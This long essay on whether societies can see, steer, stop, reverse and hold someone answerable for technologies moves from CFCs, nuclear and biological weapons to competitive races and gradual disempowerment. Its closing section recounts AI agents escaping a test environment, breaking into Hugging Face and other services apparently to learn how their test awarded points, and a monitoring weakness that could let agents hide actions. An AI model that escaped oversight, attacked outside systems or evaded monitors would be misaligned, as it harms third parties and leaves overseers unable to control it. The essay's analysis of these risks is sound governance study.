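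People can be responsible for an accident they could not have predicted, provided that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A firework maker cannot predict where each spark will land but can predict that sparks will set fire to dry grass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having started to drink when he knew he would be driving. In the same way, a company that releases a system it cannot predict may be responsible for the release.

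Matthias is still right about some cases. Suppose developers, testers and users all take reasonable care, and the system causes a kind of harm that no one had thought of. The law can still make the company pay compensation, as it does with an airline after a crash, and this can close the financial part of the responsibility gap. But the part that concerns guilt remains, because it would be unfair to blame anyone, and criminal courts usually require knowledge or intention before they punish.

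Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that, however often such cases occur, nobody is likely to prevent an accident if nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for it. Training a commander, or writing down who must check what, therefore helps to prevent accidents as well as to identify who was at fault afterwards.

### Five questions to ask of any technology

These accounts suggest five questions about a society and a technology.

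1. Can the society *see* what developers and users are doing with it, and with what effects?
2. Can it *steer* development and use towards some purposes and away from others?
3. Can it *stop* a line of development or a use, at least for a time?
4. Can it *reverse* what has already happened, by withdrawing the technology or undoing its effects?
5. Can it *hold someone answerable* when things go wrong?

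This list combines ideas from several authors. Seeing corresponds to the thermostat's measurement and to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Steering needs both a goal and a means of correction. Research moratoria are a way of stopping, and corrigibility is largely the ability to reverse. Only the last question has no counterpart in a thermostat, because people don't hold a thermostat responsible for the temperature of a room.

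A government may be able to stop the use of a technology without being able to reverse its effects. If it bans the sale of a pesticide, for example, it may still find traces in the soil thirty years later. It may also be able to observe a technology in detail but have no means of acting on it.

### Four cases

The table scores four technologies that governments have tried hard to restrict, to give some idea of what the answers look like in practice. The scores are rough judgements about the world as a whole, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

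| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Human reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in figures | About 99% phased out | About 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, 12,000 now; nine states have them | Nearly 190 states in the treaty; one secret programme lasted 17 years after it took effect | No confirmed birth in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep |
| See | Yes | Partly | Poorly | Partly |
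| Steer | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Stop | Nearly | No | Partly | Yes, so far |
| Reverse | Slowly | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Hold answerable | Partly | Hardly | Hardly | Only where the law forbids it |

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic coolants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined the protocol.

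CFCs fit Collingridge's dilemma well, since people discovered the harm after more than forty years of use. But change turned out to be affordable, because few companies made the chemicals and they could sell substitutes. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and in 2019 other researchers traced at least 40 to 60% of the rise to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. According to a United Nations assessment, it should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce those as well.

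Control over nuclear weapons is much weaker. No international body has been able to make the nuclear powers disarm, although the weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Holding anyone answerable has been harder still. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. A tribunal later awarded the islanders more than two billion dollars, but the fund meant to pay them had started with 150 million.

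In their 1995 article "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi question the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Designers they interviewed at American weapons laboratories said their work depended heavily on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this *tacit* knowledge, because nobody has written it down and perhaps nobody could. They point out that the Soviet Union took about four years to copy the American bomb although spies had supplied its design, and that Britain took about five although British scientists had worked on the original. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

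A later case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the country had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a material used in one of its warheads. The staff who had produced it in the 1980s had left, and their records were poor. But the laboratories learned to make it again, after delays and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The simplest type of bomb also requires less skill. The United States used one on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built six before dismantling them. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore shows that forgetting could make a return to nuclear weapons slow and uncertain, which would help a good deal in a crisis, but not that it could make a return impossible.

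The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. After the convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but no official is known to have stood trial for it.

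The Biological Weapons Convention had some value. The United States had already ended its offensive programme and destroyed its stocks, and today no government openly claims a right to such weapons. But the Soviet case shows that the number of countries in a treaty can be a misleading measure of control. By that measure, biological weapons would have seemed well controlled in 1985, while the Soviet Union was committing the largest violation of the convention.

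Human reproductive cloning looks like the clearest case of successful control. Researchers in Scotland produced Dolly in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many countries soon made it a crime to clone people. A British law of 2001 sets a maximum sentence of ten years. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United States has never passed a federal ban. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence.

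Laws are only part of the reason for the restraint on human cloning. Cloning often fails, and a doctor who tried it would risk miscarriages and sick children for very few customers. The field's specialists also know one another and depend on public money and hospital permits, which gives it the advantages that *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes to research in general. The same article says that researchers have easily got around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell work. The technique has continued to improve, and Chinese scientists reported two cloned monkeys in 2018. It is unknown whether the restraint would last if cloning became safe and cheap.

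### "No longer fully"

The claim that people no longer fully control a technology implies that they once did. None of the four cases supports that implication. With CFCs, control increased over time. During the first forty years nobody could see the damage, so nobody could have avoided it. Manufacturers were confident in their product, but that confidence did not amount to control. After 1974, governments learned most of what they can now do about these chemicals.

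The complaint is also older than AI. Donatelli recalls that after the Second World War, Anders and other German philosophers, such as Hans Jonas, wrote as if human beings were children playing with guns. In his account, the bioethics of the 1970s instead treated medical inventions such as organ transplants and life-support machines as a reason to rethink old moral rules and give people more choice. If technology was already out of control in 1945, people cannot have lost full control of it in 2022, unless the two claims concern different technologies or different kinds of control.

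Even the Montreal Protocol did not achieve full control over ozone-depleting chemicals. It did not prevent several years of illegal production, and nobody has compensated the people who got skin cancer because of the thinner ozone layer. If the standard is full control, a critic can declare any technology out of control, and a company that wants to avoid regulation can argue that control was always an illusion. The five questions allow more modest claims, such as that a government can stop a technology but cannot see most of its effects.

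People sometimes lose control they had. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. American officials can accurately say that they see less of the Russian arsenal than they did, and they can name the year the inspections ended.

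When a technology has only just come into wide use, it may be more accurate to say that society does not yet control it than that society no longer does. The difference affects what people should do. If a town's fire brigade has been disbanded, residents should find out who disbanded it, but if a new town has never had one, they need to recruit firefighters. The next fire is equally dangerous in both towns, and the lack of a brigade does not mean that fires cannot be put out in either.

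## How control can be lost while everyone still makes choices

A town can lose its volunteer fire brigade without anyone deciding to disband it. One member takes a job twenty miles away, another moves somewhere cheaper, and one evening too few people answer the alarm. Several writers think a society can lose control of a technology, or fail to gain it, in the same way, while everyone makes sensible decisions.

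This idea overlaps with *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines the form of society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong version, in which technology determines social change, from a weaker one, in which society also has some influence on technology. If determinists are right, technology is *autonomous*, meaning that no person or group effectively directs its development, whether or not any machine acts by itself. But technology could also be autonomous for more ordinary reasons, such as rivalry between the people who use it, which people can sometimes change.

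### Efficiency as the only criterion

In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954), Ellul argued that technical choices have become automatic. When people can measure the results of two methods, they adopt the more efficient one, and the person choosing only reads off the measurement. A surgeon who learns that a new operation saves more patients does not feel free to keep using the old one. She still makes a decision, but any competent surgeon would make the same one. Ellul thought this habit had spread from workshops to offices, schools and sport, where people had once also asked whether a method was customary or beautiful.

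Efficiency cannot be the only criterion, however, because somebody has to decide what to count. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of other airliners but burned far more fuel per passenger, so whether it was efficient depends on whether one counts hours or fuel. A defender of Ellul could reply that people usually count whatever is easy to measure, such as money or time, without noticing that they have decided anything. That is plausible, but it describes a bad habit that people could change, not a law of technology.

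Societies also sometimes put another value ahead of efficiency. Most shops in Germany stay closed on Sundays, although opening them would make better use of the buildings. Without the law, a single shopkeeper could hardly stay closed, because a rival who opened on Sundays would take some of her customers. A person's ability to refuse the more efficient option therefore depends on what her competitors do.

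### Severino: how a means becomes the end

The Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino centred his argument on rivalry. He presented the argument, which has six steps, in a 1998 lecture in Moscow, later published as *Technics, Nihilism, Truth* (Severino, 2011).

1. Capitalism, communism, democracy and Christianity each use technology as a means to their own ends.
2. These forces conflict. A world organised for profit, for example, is not a world organised for Christian solidarity.
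3. To prevail, each force must preserve and increase the power of the technology it controls.
4. Each must therefore stop its own values from weakening that technology.
5. No binding truth about how people should live prevents this, because modern philosophy has destroyed the belief in eternal truths.
6. The growth of technology therefore becomes each force's main aim, and its original end becomes a means to that growth.

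Severino thinks technology has a goal of its own, which is to increase without limit the capacity to achieve goals. In *Capitalismo senza futuro* (Severino, 2012), he explains that the "decline" of capitalism need not mean the disappearance of private profit. Companies might go on earning profits, but they would do so to keep technology growing. He says he is only showing what people are destined to want, not giving advice.

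Soviet history supports the claim that a force must not let its values weaken its technology. In 1949 officials prepared a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois philosophy. They cancelled it, reportedly after the head of the atomic project warned that the bomb could not be built without those theories. The year before, the authorities had suppressed genetics, which the bomb did not require, and Soviet plant breeding suffered for years.

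Severino himself takes the Soviet example further, saying that the Soviet Union had to give up state socialism to save its technology, above all its nuclear arsenal, and that the power of this technology then became Russia's goal. Russia kept the arsenal, but its research spending fell sharply in the 1990s, which would be odd if strengthening technology had become its main aim.

It is also doubtful that strengthening a means turns it into an end. A trade union needs a strike fund if it wants employers to take its threats seriously. The fund becomes the end if the union later refuses to strike for fear of emptying it, but a union that spends the money on a strike has strengthened a means for years without forgetting what it was for. Severino expects the worse outcome because the rivalry goes on, so nobody can safely stop. In that case the effort should slacken when a rival disappears, and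 American military spending did fall from about 6% of national output in the mid-1980s to about 3% by the end of the 1990s. Severino could answer that civilian technology kept growing, but people also wanted the telephones and medicines, so growth alone does not show that growth was the aim.

Severino says that technology cannot become people's highest aim while they still believe in binding truths. The Old Order Amish in North America are a useful test of this. In many of their communities, members decide together whether a device would harm their common life, and may allow a telephone in a shed by the lane but not in the house. The Amish now number about 400,000 and are growing fast, so a group that restricts its tools need not disappear. But states with modern armies protect them, so they are a poor guide to whether a state could do the same.

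Nicoletta Cusano tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on rivals in *Etica e tecnica nell'era digitale* (Ferro and Taddio, 2022), an issue of an Italian philosophy journal. She argues that a tool should be effective, that constraints make it less effective, and that tools therefore develop towards independence from their users. She considers the objection that early hunters replaced stones with spears to protect their own lives, so the tool served them throughout. She replies that they switched because the stone was less effective, and that the pursuit of effectiveness has no limit. But the spear was more effective at a particular task, killing animals from a safe distance, and a spear that flew in unpredictable directions would be much less useful for that task even though it would be more independent of the hunter.

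In *La questione della tecnica al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the philosopher Floriana Ferro objects that Severino gives no guidance on what to do about a dangerous technology. Severino's solution is to recognise that everything is eternal and that change is an illusion. In the journal issue, Francesco Valagussa observes that this insight cannot lead to any new practice, and Severino would probably agree. But anyone who accepts only the part of his argument about rivalry can still ask the practical question of whether the rivals could agree to limit it.

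### Drift, reverse adaptation and momentum

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) describes two processes. One is *drift*, in which people respond to the side effects of one technology with another, and over decades society moves in a direction that nobody chose. For instance, an air conditioner cools a flat by blowing heat into the street, which gives the neighbours a reason to buy one too.

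In *reverse adaptation*, people change their ends to suit the means they have. A history teacher may want her pupils to learn to weigh evidence. If her school buys a machine that marks multiple-choice papers, she may gradually start to aim at the kind of knowledge it can mark. Winner was thinking mainly of large organisations, which may look for a mission that matches their equipment, influence the officials who regulate them, or promote the needs they serve.

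Not every change of this kind is a loss. Many people who bought a camera to record a holiday came to enjoy photography for its own sake. One test is whether people would still approve of the new aim if somebody reminded them of the old one. The photographers probably would, but the history teacher might be embarrassed.

The American historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, said that large systems acquire *momentum*. As a system grows, companies invest in equipment that has no other use, engineers build careers on specialized skills, and customers come to rely on the service. Hughes thought that society shapes a young system more easily than a mature one, and that a mature system has more influence on society. This helps explain why, in Collingridge's dilemma, change has become expensive by the time people know they need it.

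One of Hughes's examples is the German chemical company BASF. Before the First World War, its chemists learned to make ammonia from hydrogen and nitrogen under high pressure. The ammonia went into fertiliser and, during the war, into explosives. After the war, the company looked for other uses for its large plants and many experts in high-pressure chemistry. It made methanol and then, from 1927, petrol from coal. But new oil fields and the Depression made ordinary petrol much cheaper. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for the synthetic petrol.

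Hughes argued that momentum helps to explain how the company came to depend on a regime that wanted fuel for war. Momentum made this choice cheaper than the others, but it does not excuse the managers who made it, since they could have accepted a loss and closed the plant.

Momentum does not always lead to the best design, either. In the 1840s, British railway companies disagreed about how far apart the rails should be. Broad-gauge trains were faster in official trials, but the narrower gauge already had about seven times as much track, and Parliament made it the standard for most new lines in 1846. Jedlička uses this "gauge war" as an example of how a political decision can steer an industry. He adds that the United States had more than twenty gauges before its Civil War, and that the Union's victory did much to determine which one became standard. Such cases are hard to reconcile with Ellul's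 account, unless fitting in with existing track counts as a form of efficiency.

### A race that neither side wants

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited form of determinism in his 2015 article "On Technological Determinism". As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues summarize it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Dafoe accepts that people can make uncompetitive choices for a time, but argues that economic and military competition limits the outcome on a large scale. A state may refuse a weapon, or a company a machine, but it then risks losing wars or customers to those that did not. Eventually, most of the surviving states and companies will be ones that adopted competitive technology, whatever their members would have preferred. Kulveit and colleagues also quote MacInnes and others (2024), who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it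 is good for people".

Japan is a good test of Dafoe's view. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns, who had won the country's civil wars, restricted gun-making, and Japanese firearms then changed little for two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set about building a modern army. The ending supports Dafoe, but Japan stayed free of the pressure to compete for longer than "for a time" suggests. The shoguns had no strong rivals at home, and the sea kept foreign ones away, which suggests that this pressure can be weak.

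A simple game shows how the pressure works. Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, are each deciding whether to heed the 2026 calls to slow AI down. Each can slow or race. The table lists A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that racing *dominates* slowing. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, though neither has made a mistake or misunderstood its own interests. Each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

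Now suppose that an inspector reliably imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who races. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and only 2 (4 − 2) by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 0 (2 − 2) by racing. Each laboratory now does better by slowing, whatever the other does, so both slow and the inspector penalizes nobody. The Montreal Protocol uses a similar device by barring its members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined.

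Racing always brings a laboratory 1 more than slowing, so the penalty deters racing only if the expected penalty is greater than 1. If the penalty is 2, the inspector must catch more than half of those who race.

Two laboratories that expect to face the same choice many times may not need an inspector. Suppose that each slows until the other races, and then races from then on. A laboratory that breaks this arrangement gains 1 at once (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always *d*, it expects to lose *d*/(1 − *d*) in later rounds. This is at least as much as it gains when *d* is at least one half, so the arrangement can then hold. It breaks down if the laboratories believe that the first to build a very powerful system will win for good, because then they expect no later rounds.

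The result also depends on the numbers. If both laboratories slowing were worth 5 to each instead of 3, neither would want to race as long as it trusted the other to slow. If both racing led to a disaster worth 0 to each, a laboratory that was sure its rival would race would do better to slow and get 1. Both beliefs about AI and politics affect these values. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) points out that when governments treat AI as a matter of national power, slowing down can be portrayed as weakness rather than prudence. A minister who expects that accusation has a reason to race even if she thinks the country would be better off slowing. Whether a race is unavoidable can therefore depend on whose gains and losses the numbers represent.

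### Bicycles and boilers

Sociologists who study how technologies come about have mostly rejected determinism. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a history of the bicycle that became a standard example of *social constructivism*, the view that social groups decide what a technology is for and when it counts as working. In the 1870s the usual bicycle had a very high front wheel. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was risky to ride, while many women and older men thought it too dangerous. Pinch and Bijker say these groups were in effect dealing with two different machines, one daring and the other unsafe. Low bicycles with a chain appeared from 1879, but the modern design took almost twenty years to become standard.

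John Dunlop designed his air tyre of 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not want a smoother ride and laughed at it, until riders with air tyres began to win. The tyre now solved a different problem, how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker conclude that we cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people first had to agree on what "better" meant.

The tyre example also gives Dafoe some support. Cyclists chose speed as the standard for judging tyres. Once they had agreed on it, a racer who kept solid tyres on principle would have lost, so competition determined which tyre racers used.

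Andrew Feenberg, who criticised Heidegger for leaving no room for redesign, argues that citizens can change such standards. His example is the steamboat boiler. Boiler explosions killed about 2,500 people on American rivers in the first half of the nineteenth century. Owners resisted the cost of safer boilers, and passengers kept buying tickets. In 1852 Congress imposed strict rules on how companies built and inspected boilers. Engineers today regard a safe boiler as a properly made one, rather than as a costly concession to politics. Feenberg infers that what engineers call efficient reflects earlier political decisions, which is a good answer to Ellul.

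The historian Alex Roland, as summarised by Jedlička, makes a similar point about weapons. Technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Each laboratory in the race game has the same choice, but that does not help much, because if it holds back, its rival goes ahead. The steamboat owners escaped this problem because one legislature could bind them all, but no legislature can bind AI companies in every country.

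### How both sides can be right

Both sides have a good case about railways, but on different questions. After Prussia used trains to move its armies in 1866 and 1870, no great power on the European continent could safely do without them, whatever its people thought about smoke or noise. This competition did not determine who owned the railways or how they treated poor passengers. A British law of 1844, for example, required railway companies to run at least one cheap train a day with covered seats for third-class passengers, some of whom had been travelling in open wagons, exposed to the rain.

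Constructivists are most convincing about a technology's early years and the particular forms it takes, and Dafoe about the long run and whether rival states adopt a technology at all. Hughes's account of momentum connects the two by explaining how a choice that was open at first can later become hard to change. The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Governments phased out CFCs after more than forty years of use, and the atomic bomb set off an arms race within a few years of its invention.

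### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument about competition from particular technologies to whole societies, without assuming that AI systems rebel or suddenly become much more capable. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, and give two reasons. People deliberately influence these institutions, for example by voting or going on strike. The institutions also need people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more.

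Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator must avoid driving his own police to revolt. If AI systems come to do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will lose this reason for serving people. Companies and governments that keep people in charge on principle may then fall behind those that do not.

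The main evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that revenue from AI would have a similar effect. Norway is a partial exception. It has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its example suggests only that a government with strong institutions can survive such an income.

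Retired people are another test, since they do little paid work and no military service, yet governments in rich countries spend large sums on them, partly because they vote. This shows that a legal right can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that pensioners have working children and neighbours who would not tolerate seeing them starve. Nobody has yet observed a state that could do without the labour of nearly all its citizens.

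Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer relied on what they earned. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may become richer but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer be sure of necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

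Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more companies gain by getting around it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the process.

### Criticisms and replies

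Jedlička calls this argument technologically deterministic, at least in how it constructs its scenario. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past societies did resist new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

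The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, and give reasons for doubting it. The Luddites are also a discouraging example, because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička's more recent example, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, is better, because the writers won contractual limits on the use of AI. But they won because the studios could not do without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power.

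Jedlička's point about timing is more damaging to the forecast. People who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason to use it while they still have it. He compares the effect of such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might instead provoke the resistance that prevents disempowerment. He uses the term *social singularity* for a break in social life caused by people's expectations of very powerful AI, perhaps before any such AI exists.

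*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a different reply. It proposes a company-like legal form for AI agents and considers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment. Part of its answer is that the remedies are political, since humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It is right that people would not lose their legal rights just by losing their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue. They worry that voting will change less because politicians will rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. The right to vote therefore does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how much a vote would achieve.

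Other writers have suggested how this process could start. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) suggests that people will hand decisions to AI because they get worse results when they decide for themselves, until society comes to resist human decision-making. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are faster than people working alone but their work reflects their members' values less well, the economy may reward work that fewer people would endorse. This seems a more realistic first stage than the sudden replacement of workers, and researchers could look for it now by comparing what people write with and without an assistant.

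*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this process inside a government. In its account, officials who see human deliberation as a wasteful delay delegate more decisions to AI, people get less practice at making them, and eventually nobody is able to challenge the results. The early steps are easy to imagine, but the final claim is too strong because people can often relearn a lost skill. American weapons laboratories did so after forgetting how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

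*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Competition between companies and states may explain the loss of influence, but it doesn't show that the loss would last. To argue that it would, Kulveit and colleagues rely largely on the prospect of automated police and armies. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers whose officers had ordered them to fire on crowds mutinied instead, and the tsar abdicated within a week. A government with machines in place of those soldiers might not face a mutiny, if it could rely on the machines to obey.

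## How much control people have over AI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause suggests that people could still decide whether to continue training an AI, even though the break-in suggests that they had lost control over what some agents did.

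### Losing control of a system

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active from passive loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report, which was written by an international group of experts. In *active* loss of control, an AI system evades or opposes human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors are doing the same. Under the strictest definition, control is lost when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly.

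The break-in at Hugging Face was active, but it doesn't meet the strict definition. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company learned on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test awarded points.

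The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, uses a broader definition. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July incident comes closer to this definition, because OpenAI failed to constrain the agents and did not notice the attack in time to stop it. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. But the panel treats the incident as a warning about more capable systems and does not claim that people have already lost control for good.

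*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* uses a definition that is easier to meet, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The words "no longer" raise the same difficulty as before, since nobody could ever predict in detail what a large neural network would do. Developers may still have had enough control over a particular system, in the sense that it stayed inside its test environment until it got out.

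### Losing control of a technology

A society can also lose control of a technology even when every system works as its owner intends. If a hospital lets a program decide who gets a bed and nobody has time to check its decisions, patients and doctors can no longer influence the result.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writers on the subject never explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, so control over a crop, or over an AI system, is only part of what people need. On this definition, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, an AI agent that crashes a hospital's booking system prevents the staff from treating patients.

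Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it includes rain stopping a family's picnic, and they accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. Cases that fit the definition are therefore not evidence that AI has made things worse. Their more useful point is that control depends on who has it and at what level. In July, for example, OpenAI lost control of a test but could still decide whether to continue training, while Hugging Face had no say in the test or that decision.

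The table therefore gives two answers to each of the five questions: can a society see a technology, steer it, stop it, reverse it, and hold someone answerable for it? The answers are rough judgements as of late October 2026.

| | AI companies, over their own systems | Governments and the public, over AI |
|---|---|---|
| See | Partly, and sometimes late | Poorly |
| Steer | Mostly | Partly, in a few places |
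| Stop | Yes, for weeks at a time | Some products, but not development so far |
| Reverse | Partly | Hardly |
| Hold answerable | They can trace some failures afterwards | Too early to tell |

### See

OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training run in which a model could use software tools, and had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. Its new system uses simple detectors to pick out suspicious activity and passes those cases to more powerful programs. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

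This monitoring is a large improvement on discovering an attack a week after it ended, but it is expensive. It uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and a company in a race has a reason to save that money. AI also does much of the monitoring, and OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. People could hardly read so many records themselves, but a monitoring program may have the same blind spots as the agents it monitors, particularly if the same company trained both.

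On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's systems if it gives them access, but may still have to trust the company's word that it has repaired them.

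Governments may not hear about an AI incident until months later. In June, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody reported it to the Australian government until September. Such a delay is especially bad with software, because whoever runs the portal needs to know quickly whether other systems have the same weakness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by having airlines and pilots report near misses, so that airlines could learn from each other's mistakes.

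Before the summer's incidents became public, the same panel had described how little outsiders know. According to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, the panel's preliminary report of July found that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the report on an "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence for an important decision may arrive too late to be useful. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that some of the evidence exists earlier and companies have it.

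### Steer

If AI systems are taking over AI research, the people who appear to steer the technology may do so only in name. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

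By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Several internal teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments noticed attendance falling in 2026, and one has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements.

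These figures measure how much work agents do, not who decides what the work is for. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to train or release a system, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Over the previous six months, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

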